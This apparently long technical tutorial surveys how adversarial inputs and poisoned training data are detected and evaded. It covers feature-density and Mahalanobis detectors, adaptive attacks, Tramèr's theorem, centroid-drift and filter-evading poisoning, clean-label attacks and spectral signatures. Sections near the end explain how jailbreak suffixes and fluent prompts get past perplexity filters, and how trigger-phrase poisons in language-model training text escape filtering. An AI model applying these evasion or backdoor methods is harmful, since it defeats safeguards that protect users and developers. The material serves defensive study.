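Fenaux and Kerschbaum call an adversarial example "grounded" if the attacker built it from a benign input. If a photograph has a resemblance score of 0.90 and its altered version scores 0.88, nearly all of the resemblance was there before the attack. To get that resemblance, the attacker needed only one ordinary photograph, which may not have been in the training set. This comparison is harder to make for an email campaign because the defender may not have the source message.

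Chance matches are also common when there are few features or many attempts. With three yes-or-no features, one random input in eight is a perfect match. Suppose one unaltered malicious message in 200 happens to pass a one-class model. A campaign of 10,000 such messages would include about 50 that pass, and an analyst who looked only at those 50 might conclude that the attacker knew the company's mail well. But the acceptance rate for the whole campaign would be about 0.5 percent, the rate expected by chance.

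## Can resemblance scores be used to detect adversarial inputs?

A defender can also screen inputs by rejecting those that score too low for resemblance to legitimate data. To build most detectors of this kind, an analyst chooses a representation, such as pixels, word counts or the features inside a trained network, and fits a model of clean data in it. The analyst then uses the scores of held-out data to set the threshold below which the detector rejects an input.

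An analyst can set the approximate false-alarm rate in advance by choosing the threshold on held-out data, but can't do the same for the detection rate, which depends on attacks nobody has seen yet. Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore separate detectors that learn from examples of attacks from those that use only clean data. The recipe belongs to the second group, although several well-known versions use some attack examples for tuning.

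### Scores based on a network's features

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie off the data manifold and estimated density to find them. They computed the average kernel value between an image's features in the classifier's last hidden layer and those of training examples from the predicted class. If the classifier labels an altered picture of a cat "truck", the detector compares the picture's features with those of real trucks.

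They tracked this score while an attack altered handwritten digits in many small steps. The density under the correct class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed around when the classifier changed its answer. They expected an attack image to move towards the wrong class without quite reaching it, which would leave its density low enough to detect. They also warned that the method may fail when an image ends up very near the wrong class's data.

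For those cases they added a second score. They ran each image through the network 50 times, using dropout to switch off a different random set of units each time, and treated the image as suspicious if the answers varied a lot. A logistic regression combined the two scores. On the digits, it ranked a randomly chosen attack image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 92.6 percent of the time. The harmless images included some with random noise, so the detector could not succeed by flagging everything noisy.

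A ranking figure like this can overstate how well the detector would work in use. Suppose the scores of harmless and attack images follow bell curves of the same width. A ranking accuracy of 92.6 percent then means the detector catches about 66 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and only about 39 percent at a rate of 1 percent. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

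Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance instead of kernels. Their method treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cluster and scores an input by its distance from the nearest class mean. All classes share one covariance matrix because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, a single class usually has too few examples to estimate its own. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, while the relevant layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. A covariance matrix estimated from one class would therefore have no inverse, which the distance requires.

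As a refinement, the method first shifts the input slightly towards the nearest class mean, which is meant to widen the gap between clean and foreign inputs. It also computes the distance at several layers, because an image whose final features resemble those of a typical truck may still look odd in an earlier layer. It combines these distances with weights from a logistic regression.

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lee and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean. This was about as accurate as the network's normal output, or more so. But that result mainly shows that the classes are well separated. A detector depends on how well the Gaussian fits the edges of each cluster, and a poor fit there would hardly affect classification.

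An analyst can also fit a one-class support vector machine to the features. With a Gaussian kernel and $\nu = 1$, its score is the same average kernel value that Feinman and colleagues used, so it should fail on the same attacks.

Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, borrowed another method from factory inspection that trains on clean data. Ten small student networks learn to reproduce the features that a trained teacher network computes for clean images. On an unfamiliar image, the students' features should differ from the teacher's and from one another's, and the score measures how much they differ. This avoids modelling the shape of the feature clusters, but the students have to learn how the teacher turns images into features, which is harder for varied photographs than for digits.

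### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers with perfect, limited or zero knowledge. Perfect and limited knowledge mean much the same as before, but here they refer to knowledge of the detector. An attacker with zero knowledge doesn't know that a detector exists.

The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 photographs even against attackers who knew nothing about it. In 80 percent of cases, the attack image had a higher density under its wrong label than the original image had under the right one. Feinman and colleagues had warned of this case. No threshold can separate attacks from originals if the attacks usually look more typical than the images they came from.

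On MNIST digits, the detector did catch attackers with zero knowledge. Attackers with perfect knowledge evaded it by making larger changes, at which people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit. The table shows the average straight-line distance between the original and the attack image for several detectors:

| Detector | Data | Distance with no detector | Distance when evading the detector |
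|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density on the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Variation under dropout | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 1.1 |
| Separate network reading an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

All the changes to CIFAR-10 images were still invisible to people. The dropout detector was harder to evade on photographs than any other, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

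The attacker didn't need the defender's data either. In another test on the digits, the defender built the density detector from 95 percent of the training data, and the attacker estimated density from the remaining 5 percent. The attack still worked, and it required no larger changes to the digits than with perfect knowledge. Two samples from the same source give similar density estimates, so anyone with similar data can approximate the information used by a detector based on resemblance to legitimate data.

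Detectors restrict the attacker's search only slightly. A great many images near a given photograph fool an undefended classifier. The detector rules out those that score below a threshold, and the attacker has to find one among the rest. Both the score and the classifier's answer come from features that an attacker can manipulate.

Testing a detector only against weak attacks can make it look more effective than it is. The network that reads an inner layer detected 99 percent of attacks made with two simple methods. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81 percent and raised false alarms on 28 percent of clean images. Even an attack designed for a particular detector can be too weak to test it properly. The dropout detector still caught 60 percent of the images from their first attempt to evade it. After they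 changed what the attack optimised, it succeeded 98 percent of the time.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it can be to notice that an image has been tampered with than to work out what it originally showed. With unlimited computing time, a detector that withstands attacks up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks up to half that size.

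The theorem concerns a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Tramèr calls it robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either rejects it or labels it correctly. From any such detector, one can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$:

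1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search for any input within $\epsilon/2$ that it accepts, and use that one's label.

Suppose a digit 3 sits at position 0 on a line, and the detector is robust on it at a distance of 2. An attacker moves it to 0.9, and the detector rejects it. The new classifier searches everything within 1 of the altered digit, from −0.1 to 1.9. All these positions are within 2 of the original, so the detector either rejects them or labels them as a 3. The detector accepts at least one of them, because the range includes the original at 0. The search therefore always ends with the right label.

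This is how error-correcting codes work. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector for changes of up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. An attack at distance $\epsilon$ can't pass with a wrong label, because the point halfway between it and the original image is within $\epsilon/2$ of both and must share a label with each. The drawback is that the detector rejects more clean images. If the classifier is robust on 79 percent of images, the detector may reject or mislabel up to 21 percent of clean ones.

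The search in the second step is usually far too slow to run on a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. Suppose researchers report that a detector handles 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. By the theorem, a slow classifier could then reach 90 percent accuracy under changes of up to 4 steps, when the best known result without extra training data was about 79 percent. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power. The detector result should therefore be as surprising as the classifier result would be.

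Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claimed results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors. For defences with a mathematical guarantee, the best published results for detection and classification closely matched what the theorem predicts.

The theorem still leaves room for useful detectors. A practical detector might exist even where the matching classifier would take too long to run. The definition of robustness also covers every possible change within the limit, including those made by an attacker with perfect knowledge, so a detector can reliably catch careless attackers without implying that a robust classifier exists. The theorem also does not apply to inputs with no nearby legitimate original, such as the fraudster's invoice written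 from scratch, but a resemblance score is least likely to flag these inputs.

### Detectors and tests since 2024

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors designed to recognise foreign images. All work with an existing classifier without retraining it. Earlier comparisons had mostly used natural foreign images, while this one used four attacks that targeted only the classifier and were made with no knowledge of the detectors.

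The table shows how often five of the detectors ranked an attack image as less like the training data than a clean one, on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Projected gradient descent changes an image in many small steps that push the classifier towards a wrong answer. The patch version changes only one region of the image, but the changes there can be as large as the attacker likes.

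| Score | Projected gradient descent | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, nearest class | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 73.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Probability of the top class | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
| Energy | 0.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% | 10.6% |

The energy score depends on how large the classifier's outputs are overall, with large outputs taken as a sign of a familiar image. Its 0.1 percent result against projected gradient descent means the attack images almost always scored as more familiar than clean ones. The attack probably keeps altering the image after the label has changed, until the output for the wrong class is larger than a clean image normally produces. DeepFool makes small changes, so its images stay near the boundary between classes,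 where outputs are modest.

This would also explain the uneven Mahalanobis results. The score detects features pushed far beyond a class mean, but features that have barely crossed the boundary are no further from a mean than those of many clean images. Lorenz and colleagues instead cite earlier work that attributes the robustness of Mahalanobis scores to their use of covariance.

A defender could reject images with unusually high resemblance scores as well as those with unusually low ones, as in the typicality test. This should catch more of these attacks, but an attacker who knew the rule could aim for a score between the two limits.

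Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate and reported partial success for only the two Mahalanobis methods. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of clean images, the best detector missed 48 percent of the projected gradient descent attacks. The published results for a second ImageNet classifier are identical to those for a smaller dataset, which looks like a copying error, so the other columns are a better source for the findings.

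Rojas compared the student–teacher detector with three earlier ones, including the Mahalanobis detector. Against attackers with zero knowledge, the student–teacher detector was slightly better than the Mahalanobis detector on handwritten digits and house numbers, but the Mahalanobis detector was clearly the best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the digits and house numbers, the student–teacher score passed its alarm thresholds before the changes were large enough to harm the classifier much. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it did so only when the changes reached about 8 to 16 brightness steps, after the classifier's accuracy had already fallen.

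Rojas then tested attackers with perfect knowledge, who had to fool both the classifier and the detector, with the detector set to a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. On two of the four datasets, only the student–teacher detector withstood the attacks, and on the other two, all the detectors failed. Rojas tried twelve ways of balancing the attacker's two aims, which is more thorough than trying one. But all twelve used the same basic attack, and the dropout result shows how much a detector's success can depend on the attack's design.

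*Energy-Shaped Manifold Projections Enable Adversarial Detection*, a 2025 workshop paper, trains a classifier and a detector together. An added part of the network maps each image's features onto a learned manifold, and the squared length of the result is the image's energy. Training raises the energy of attack images and lowers that of clean ones. On a version of CIFAR-10 with one class held out, the method detected fast gradient and projected gradient descent attacks but rejected few unrelated images, even though these should be further from the clean data than slightly altered photographs. The detector therefore seems to have learned to recognise traces of the attacks, and other attacks may leave different traces.

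*Detection of on-manifold adversarial attacks via latent space transformation* (Al-Fawa'reh, Abu-khalaf and colleagues, 2025) addresses network intrusions that imitate normal traffic closely enough to stay on the manifold. The detector applies an invertible transformation to a model's internal representation of the traffic and looks for changes in differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Such a transformation changes this entropy by the average logarithm of how much it stretches the space. Two inputs in equally dense regions can therefore get different scores if the transformation stretches the space around them differently.

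The method's reported results are better than those of earlier defences on two network traffic datasets, KDD99 and X-IIoTID. This suggests that measures other than distance from the manifold can detect some attacks that lie on it. The method's success against an adaptive attacker would depend on how easily the attacker could keep the entropy change within its normal range.

### Perplexity filters for language models

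Some attacks on language models add a string of tokens to a request that the model would normally refuse. An automated search picks the tokens for their effect on the model, so the string often reads as gibberish. A perplexity filter uses a second language model to measure how unpredictable each prompt is, which is called its perplexity, and rejects the prompt if its perplexity is too high.

Long ordinary text can hide such a string, so the filter may have to score short stretches of the prompt separately. But checking more stretches makes false alarms more likely. A prompt of 1,000 tokens can be split into 50 stretches of 20. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would reject about 39 percent of harmless prompts of that length. Harmless prompts can also have high perplexity if they contain computer code, lists of names, tables or a language that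 the scoring model knows poorly. A threshold based on English prose would therefore reject harmless prompts from some groups of users much more often than from others.

An adaptive attacker can restrict the search to tokens that read naturally, but this makes the search harder, much as the density detector forced larger changes to the digits. An attacker can also write a persuasive request in plain language, which has low perplexity. The filter measures how predictable the wording is, and a harmful request can be as predictable as a harmless one. The filter is therefore most useful against gibberish strings that an attacker has copied or generated with an existing tool.

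### How many alarms are real?

Attacks are rare in many systems, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of legitimate inputs. Out of a million inputs:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Legitimate inputs | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

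Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about one in 500. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Catching more attacks would hardly help, since even perfect detection would raise the number of real alarms only from 95 to 100. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would still leave only about one real alarm in every 106. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500. Measuring a rate that low would take tens of thousands of held-out legitimate examples, and the result would be reliable only if future legitimate inputs closely resembled them.

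Alarms are much more reliable when attacks are common. If one input in ten is an attack, 68 percent of the same detector's alarms are real. A detector may therefore work well in a mail filter that constantly receives spam and be nearly useless in a system that people rarely attack. In experiments that use equal numbers of clean and attack images, 95 percent of the alarms would be real.

### Uses for an imperfect detector

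Many attackers don't adapt to the detector, because they use a published tool with default settings, for example, or don't know that a detector exists. Against such attackers, the dropout detector caught 95 percent of the attacks on CIFAR-10 images in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Rojas adds that detectors tend to work best on large changes to an input, while training a classifier to withstand attacks works best on small ones, so the two can complement each other.

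A weak score is also more useful when the defender can combine results from many inputs. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 5 percent of legitimate inputs and only 30 percent of attacks. A single alarm is weak evidence of an attack, but an ordinary account that sends 100 inputs would trigger about 5 alarms, rarely more than 10, while an account that sends 100 attacks would trigger about 30. If the attacker spreads the inputs over many accounts, the defender may still be able to use the statistical tests that compare whole sets of inputs, provided that attacks make up a large enough share of the traffic. Comparison with a model trained on hidden features is another way to notice a campaign.

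The defender can also respond to an alarm by investigating further instead of rejecting the input. In the base-rate example, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which raises the probability from 0.01 to about 0.2 percent. Suppose the sender's account is also new, and new accounts are 50 times as common among attackers as among legitimate users. If the two signs are independent, the probability rises to about 9 percent, which may justify asking a person to check. Two density scores computed from the same network's features would add much less, because they will often be wrong about the same inputs.

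The right response also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A bank can ask a customer to confirm an unusual payment, so it can tolerate many false alarms. A car that brakes whenever its camera image looks unusual would be dangerous even if false alarms were rare.

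## How do poisoned training examples pass for clean ones?

Analysts usually fit a detector to clean examples. When training data has been poisoned, they may not have a set they know to be clean, because the attacker has added examples to it. The attacker may want to raise the model's error rate, control its answer to a particular input or make it leak private records. A defender who checks each example against the rest of the data may be comparing it with other poisons. A poison can therefore pass because it resembles clean data or because it resembles enough other poisons.

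### Dragging the centre of a detector

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates how many poisoned examples an attacker needs to corrupt a simple detector of network attacks. The detector accepts an input if it lies within a fixed distance $r$ of the mean of the training examples, which makes it a special case of support vector data description. Because traffic changes over time, the detector keeps learning by adding each accepted input to its training data and recomputing the mean. It ignores the inputs it rejects.

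In the earlier example of five legitimate messages, with a mean of 0.75 and a radius of 0.05, the detector rejects the attack at 0.55. The attacker instead sends a message at 0.70, on the edge of the accepted range. The detector accepts it, and the mean of the six messages is now 0.742. The next poison can be at 0.692, which lowers the mean further. After 106 poisons, the mean has fallen to 0.60 and the detector accepts the original, unaltered attack at 0.55.

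The best poison at each step lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious input. It moves the mean by $r$ divided by the number of points the detector then holds. When $i$ poisons have joined $n$ clean points, the total shift is

$$r\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; r\,\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Each poison moves the mean less than the one before, so the number needed grows exponentially with the size of the shift. With 1,000 clean points, the logarithm gives about 1,718 poisons for a shift of $r$ and 6,389 for a shift of $2r$. These are minimums, because the logarithm is an upper limit on the shift in Kloft and Laskov's theorem. Summing the series exactly gives 1,720 and 6,393.

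Real attackers may need much smaller shifts. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a research institute and fitted a detector to 1,000 of them. The 20 known exploits they tested lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the region the detector accepted. By the formula, about 60 to 196 poisons would get them accepted. The number of poisons needed grows exponentially with distance, but this hardly matters over so short a distance.

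The formula also assumes that the detector never forgets, which would prevent it from following changes in the traffic. In practice, it would keep a fixed number of points and discard one for each that it accepts. Kloft and Laskov compared several rules for choosing which one:

- If the detector removes a point's worth of weight at the current mean, every poison moves the mean by $r/n$. The total shift is exactly $ri/n$, so with $n = 1{,}000$ a shift of $r$ takes 1,000 poisons and a shift of $2r$ takes 2,000.
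- If it discards a random point, the shift is the same on average. Discarding the oldest point is about as insecure.
- If it discards the point nearest to the new one, poisons should tend to replace each other. But in simulations the shift still grew in proportion to the number of poisons, and it grew faster in higher dimensions, eventually faster than under the first rule.

On the web requests, the attacker needed poisoned examples equal to 2 to 35 percent of the original training set when the detector held 250 points and discarded the nearest one.

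An attacker who controls only part of the traffic faces a firmer limit. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the incoming points are poisons and the mean has already moved by a distance $D$. On average, the poisons push it forward by $fr/n$ per point, and the legitimate traffic pulls it back by $(1-f)D/n$. The two balance at

$$D = \frac{f}{1-f}\,r$$

An attacker who controls 5 percent of the traffic can move the mean by about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by $r$ takes half of the traffic, and moving it by $2r$ takes two thirds. By the formula, the 20 exploits require between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic. Simulations agreed closely. For the most distant exploit, the attack failed with 14 percent and succeeded with 16 percent.

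This limit holds only while the detector accepts legitimate traffic. Once the mean has moved far enough that the detector rejects some of that traffic, legitimate traffic pulls the mean back less strongly. Kloft and Laskov suggest that the detector stop learning if its false-alarm rate exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.5 percent in their tests. With that safeguard, an attacker who controls 5 percent of the traffic can move the mean by at most about 0.058 radii on average. The defender needs enough reliably legitimate traffic to measure the false-alarm rate.

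### Filtering labelled data

Developers can try to remove poisoned examples before training a classifier, a step called data sanitisation. They score every training example by how unusual it is, discard the most unusual ones and train on the rest. They reason that a poisoned example has to differ from clean data to change the classifier much.

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) fitted their filters to a separate set of trusted examples, with one filter for each class. One of the filters scores a new example by its distance from the nearest of 20 trusted examples. The attacker knew the classifier and its training data and chose poisons to maximise the classifier's error, but did not try to get past the filters. Against a linear classifier, a poison generally has more influence the further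 it lies from the clean examples, so these poisons were easy to recognise.

Paudice and colleagues added 20 percent poison to 200 training emails from the Spambase collection, which raised the error rate from 11.2 to 19.5 percent. Filtering lowered it to 11.6 percent. With 800 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, the same share of poison raised the error rate from 3.7 to 39.1 percent, and filtering lowered it to 7.0 percent. The choice of filter mattered more on the images. A filter based on local density worked best on the emails but worst on the digits, which Paudice and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating density with 784 features.

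Label flipping, a cruder attack in which the attacker takes genuine examples and changes only their labels, was harder to filter out. In one test on Spambase with 20 percent poison, the error was 18.0 percent without the filter and 14.9 percent with it. Label flipping did less damage than the other attack without the filter, but more with it. The filter can catch a flipped email only if it looks unlike the emails in its new class. Spam and legitimate mail overlap a good deal in this dataset, so many flipped emails probably look normal in either class.

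### Poisons designed to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, gave the attacker a harder task and the defender worse data. The poisons had to get past five filters, any one of which the defender might use. The defender had no trusted examples, so each filter learned from the poisoned training set. It then discarded the 5 percent of each class that scored worst on one of these measures:

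- distance from the class mean
- distance from the class mean along the line that joins the two class means
- error under a classifier trained on all the data
- distance from the subspace in which the data vary most
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

The attacker can get past the nearest-neighbour filter by sending copies of the same poison. Six identical poisons in an otherwise empty region each have five neighbours at a distance of zero, so they score as more typical than almost any genuine email. The copies also shift the subspace and the trained classifier towards them. If the defender deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

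Copies don't help against the two filters based on class means. Poison amounting to 3 percent of a class moves its mean by only about 3 percent of the distance at which the poison lies. The attacker therefore has to find the most harmful positions inside the region that these filters accept. If $C$ is the clean data, $P$ the poison, $A$ the accepted region and $\theta$ the classifier's weights, the problem is

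$$\max_{P\subset A} \; L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; L(\theta;\, C\cup P), \qquad |P| = 0.03\,|C|$$

Here $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on new examples, and $L$ is the loss that training minimises. One of the three attacks estimates how a small movement of each poison would change the trained classifier, moves the poison in the most harmful direction, and returns it to the nearest accepted position if it has left the accepted region. Koh and colleagues proved that, for linear support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, the attacker needs only two distinct poisons, one with each label, repeated as often as necessary, so using copies to fool the other filters does not weaken the attack in these cases.

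The table compares these attacks with those Paudice and colleagues tested. The error rates with poison are for classifiers trained after filtering. For Enron and IMDB, these rates come from the strongest of Koh and colleagues' attacks, and for the other two 3 percent rows, they come from the attack just described.

| Data | Attack | Poison added | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
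| Spambase emails | Ignores the filter | 20% | 11.2% | 11.6% |
| Digits 1 and 7 (800 images) | Ignores the filter | 20% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| Enron emails | Designed to pass | 3% | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | Designed to pass | 3% | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs and fish | Designed to pass | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Digits 1 and 7 (13,007 images) | Designed to pass | 3% | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

On the Enron data, 3 percent is about 124 emails. The digits withstood the attack because the two classes form tight, well-separated clusters, which leave little room inside the accepted region for harmful poisoned examples. The Enron classifier uses 5,116 word counts but was trained on only 4,137 emails, which leaves more room. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that both the number of features and the separation of the classes matter, but they did not test the two separately.

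The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, so the error rates describe a worst case. The poisoned examples only had to be possible lists of word counts, so someone who read one might see at once that no grammatical email could produce it.

A filter that measures distance only to trusted examples would defeat the copying trick, because other poisons would not affect the distance. Trusted data would probably help much less against poisons placed inside the accepted region. When Koh and colleagues designed the attack against filters fitted only to the clean data, the poisons still passed filters fitted to the poisoned data, and the attack was only slightly weaker. The class-mean filters fitted to the clean data and to the poisoned data must therefore have been nearly the same.

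An attacker could also use a generative model to produce poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) presents one called pGAN, which researchers can use to study how a system's performance and robustness trade off as the share of poisoned examples grows.

### Can a defender find the clean subset?

A defender could look for the subset of examples that makes the best classifier, instead of scoring examples one at a time. If 30 of 1,000 examples are poisons, there are about $2\times10^{57}$ ways to choose which 30 to discard, far too many to try. In *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2021) proved that even for a one-class support vector machine without slack, finding the subset that the boundary can separate from the origin by the widest margin is NP-complete. An algorithm that solved every case efficiently would also solve a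 large family of problems that most computer scientists believe to be intractable.

The proof also rules out an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best margin. It doesn't rule out rougher approximations, and many real datasets may be easier than the artificial ones in the proof. But even a perfect solution might keep some poisoned examples, because one in the middle of the clean data doesn't reduce the margin.

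Ding and colleagues therefore turned to a clustering method called DBSCAN. A core point is one with more than a set number of points within a chosen radius. DBSCAN links core points that lie within that radius of each other, adds any other points within the radius of a core point, and treats the rest as outliers. The defender runs it on each class and keeps only the largest cluster. This removes the six copies that fooled the nearest-neighbour filter, because they form a small cluster of their own.

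They proved that the largest cluster contains all the clean points and none of the poisons under certain conditions. The clean data must fill one connected region with a smooth boundary, every poison must be at least a minimum distance away from it, and there must be enough clean points to leave no gaps. The number of clean points that guarantees this doesn't depend on the number of features. It depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary, and it grows at least as fast as

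$$\left(\frac{\text{width of the clean region}}{\text{minimum distance}}\right)^{\text{intrinsic dimension}}$$

If the region is ten times as wide as the minimum distance, this factor is 100 in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. Ding and colleagues say the requirement is probably too strict, because a defender can train a good classifier without removing every poisoned example. Requiring the clean data to be connected can also cause a problem. If a company's mail consists of short replies and long newsletters with nothing in between, the defence will discard the smaller group.

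Ding and colleagues tested the defence on a dataset of mushrooms described by 112 features, using one of Koh and colleagues' attacks. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of poisons that a filter catches with the share of its discards that really are poisons:

| Filter | 4% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Distance from the class mean | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Distance along the line between class means | 0.17 | 0.30 |
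| Nearest neighbours | 0.17 | Below 0.1 |

DBSCAN did best, but the researchers adjusted its radius until it discarded as many points as there were poisons, a number a real defender wouldn't know. The F1 score then equals the share of poisons caught, so DBSCAN left about 28 percent of them in the data at the lower poison level. On artificial data, most defences lost much more accuracy when the intrinsic dimension rose than when the number of features did.

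### Correct labels and misleading features

Label flipping leaves visible mistakes, such as a dog labelled "fish", that a person checking the data could correct. In clean-label poisoning, the image looks like a fish and is labelled "fish", so that person would find nothing to correct. The image is harmful because of its position in a neural network's feature space.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a dog, $t$, as a fish. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a fish, $b$, and looks for a poison $x$ that minimises

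$$\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ gives the features in a late layer of a network that the attacker has. The first term moves the poison's features towards the dog's, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the fish. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If the defender trains a classifier on similar features, it has to put the poison on the "fish" side of the boundary, and the dog photograph may end up there as well. The attacker never has to alter the dog photograph, so a detector that screens inputs at the time of use has nothing to find.

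Suppose a feature averages about 0 for fish and about 10 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A fish photograph has a value of 0.3, and changes too small to see raise it to 9.6. The poisoned photograph is still labelled as a fish, and its pixels are almost identical to those of a typical fish photograph, so a filter that works on pixels would pass it. A filter that uses this feature would easily catch it, because its value is nearly ten standard deviations from the fish average and its nearest neighbours are dogs.

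However, the defender needs a suitable network to compute the feature. If the defender's network differs too much from the attacker's, the poison may look like an ordinary fish in that network's features, though it would then probably do the network little harm. If the defender's network has already trained on the poison labeled "fish", it may have learned to place the poison among the fish. The defender would then be using a corrupted model of normal data, as the centroid detector did after its mean moved.

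### Finding poisons by their shared direction

The spectral signatures method detects backdoor attacks using a network trained on the poisoned data. In these attacks, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small yellow square, to some training images and gives them all the same label. The trained network then assigns images with the trigger to that class but works normally on other images. Because the trigger predicts the label well, the network tends to develop features that respond strongly to it. These features can reveal the poisoned images even if the square is inconspicuous in the pixels.

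The defender takes all the training examples with one label, computes their features $h_i$ and the mean $\mu$ of those features, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each example's score is

$$s_i = \big((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender discards the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. This works if the poisons cause the direction of greatest variation. If a fraction $f$ of the examples are poisons and their features are shifted by a distance $\Delta$ from the clean ones, the variance along the shift rises by $f(1-f)\Delta^2$.

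Suppose the clean features have a variance of 2 in one direction and 1 in every other, and the poisons are shifted by 6 in one of the directions with variance 1. If 5 percent of the examples are poisons, they raise the variance in that direction to 2.71, the largest of any direction. The poisons then have an average score of about 33, compared with about 1 for clean examples. If 0.5 percent are poisons, the variance rises only to 1.18. The method then scores examples along the direction with variance 2 and misses the poisons, although each one is as far from the clean data as before.

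The subspace filter that Koh and colleagues tested discards examples that lie far outside the main directions of variation, so a concentrated group of poisons can pass by creating a main direction of its own. Spectral signatures instead flags examples that lie far along a main direction, so the same concentration exposes the poisons. A single clean-label poison like the fish at 9.6 would usually escape spectral signatures, because one example in 1,000 barely changes the variance, but checking its nearest neighbours in suitable features could find it. An attacker who knows which check the defender uses can try to keep the poisons normal by that measure too, though this would probably make them less effective.

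### Text for language models

The filtering experiments above used support vector machines and other simple classifiers, so their error rates don't indicate how well filters would work on the text used to train language models. Much of that text has no class labels, because the model learns by predicting the next token. A poisoned example can be a document in which a certain phrase is followed by the text the attacker wants the model to produce.

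As with prompts, a perplexity filter can catch gibberish but tends to miss fluent text. If the model that computes perplexity was trained on the same web pages, its training data may include the poisons, which would lower their perplexity. Copies of a poison get past a nearest-neighbour filter in a similar way. Deleting duplicates would remove exact copies, but the attacker can reword each one.

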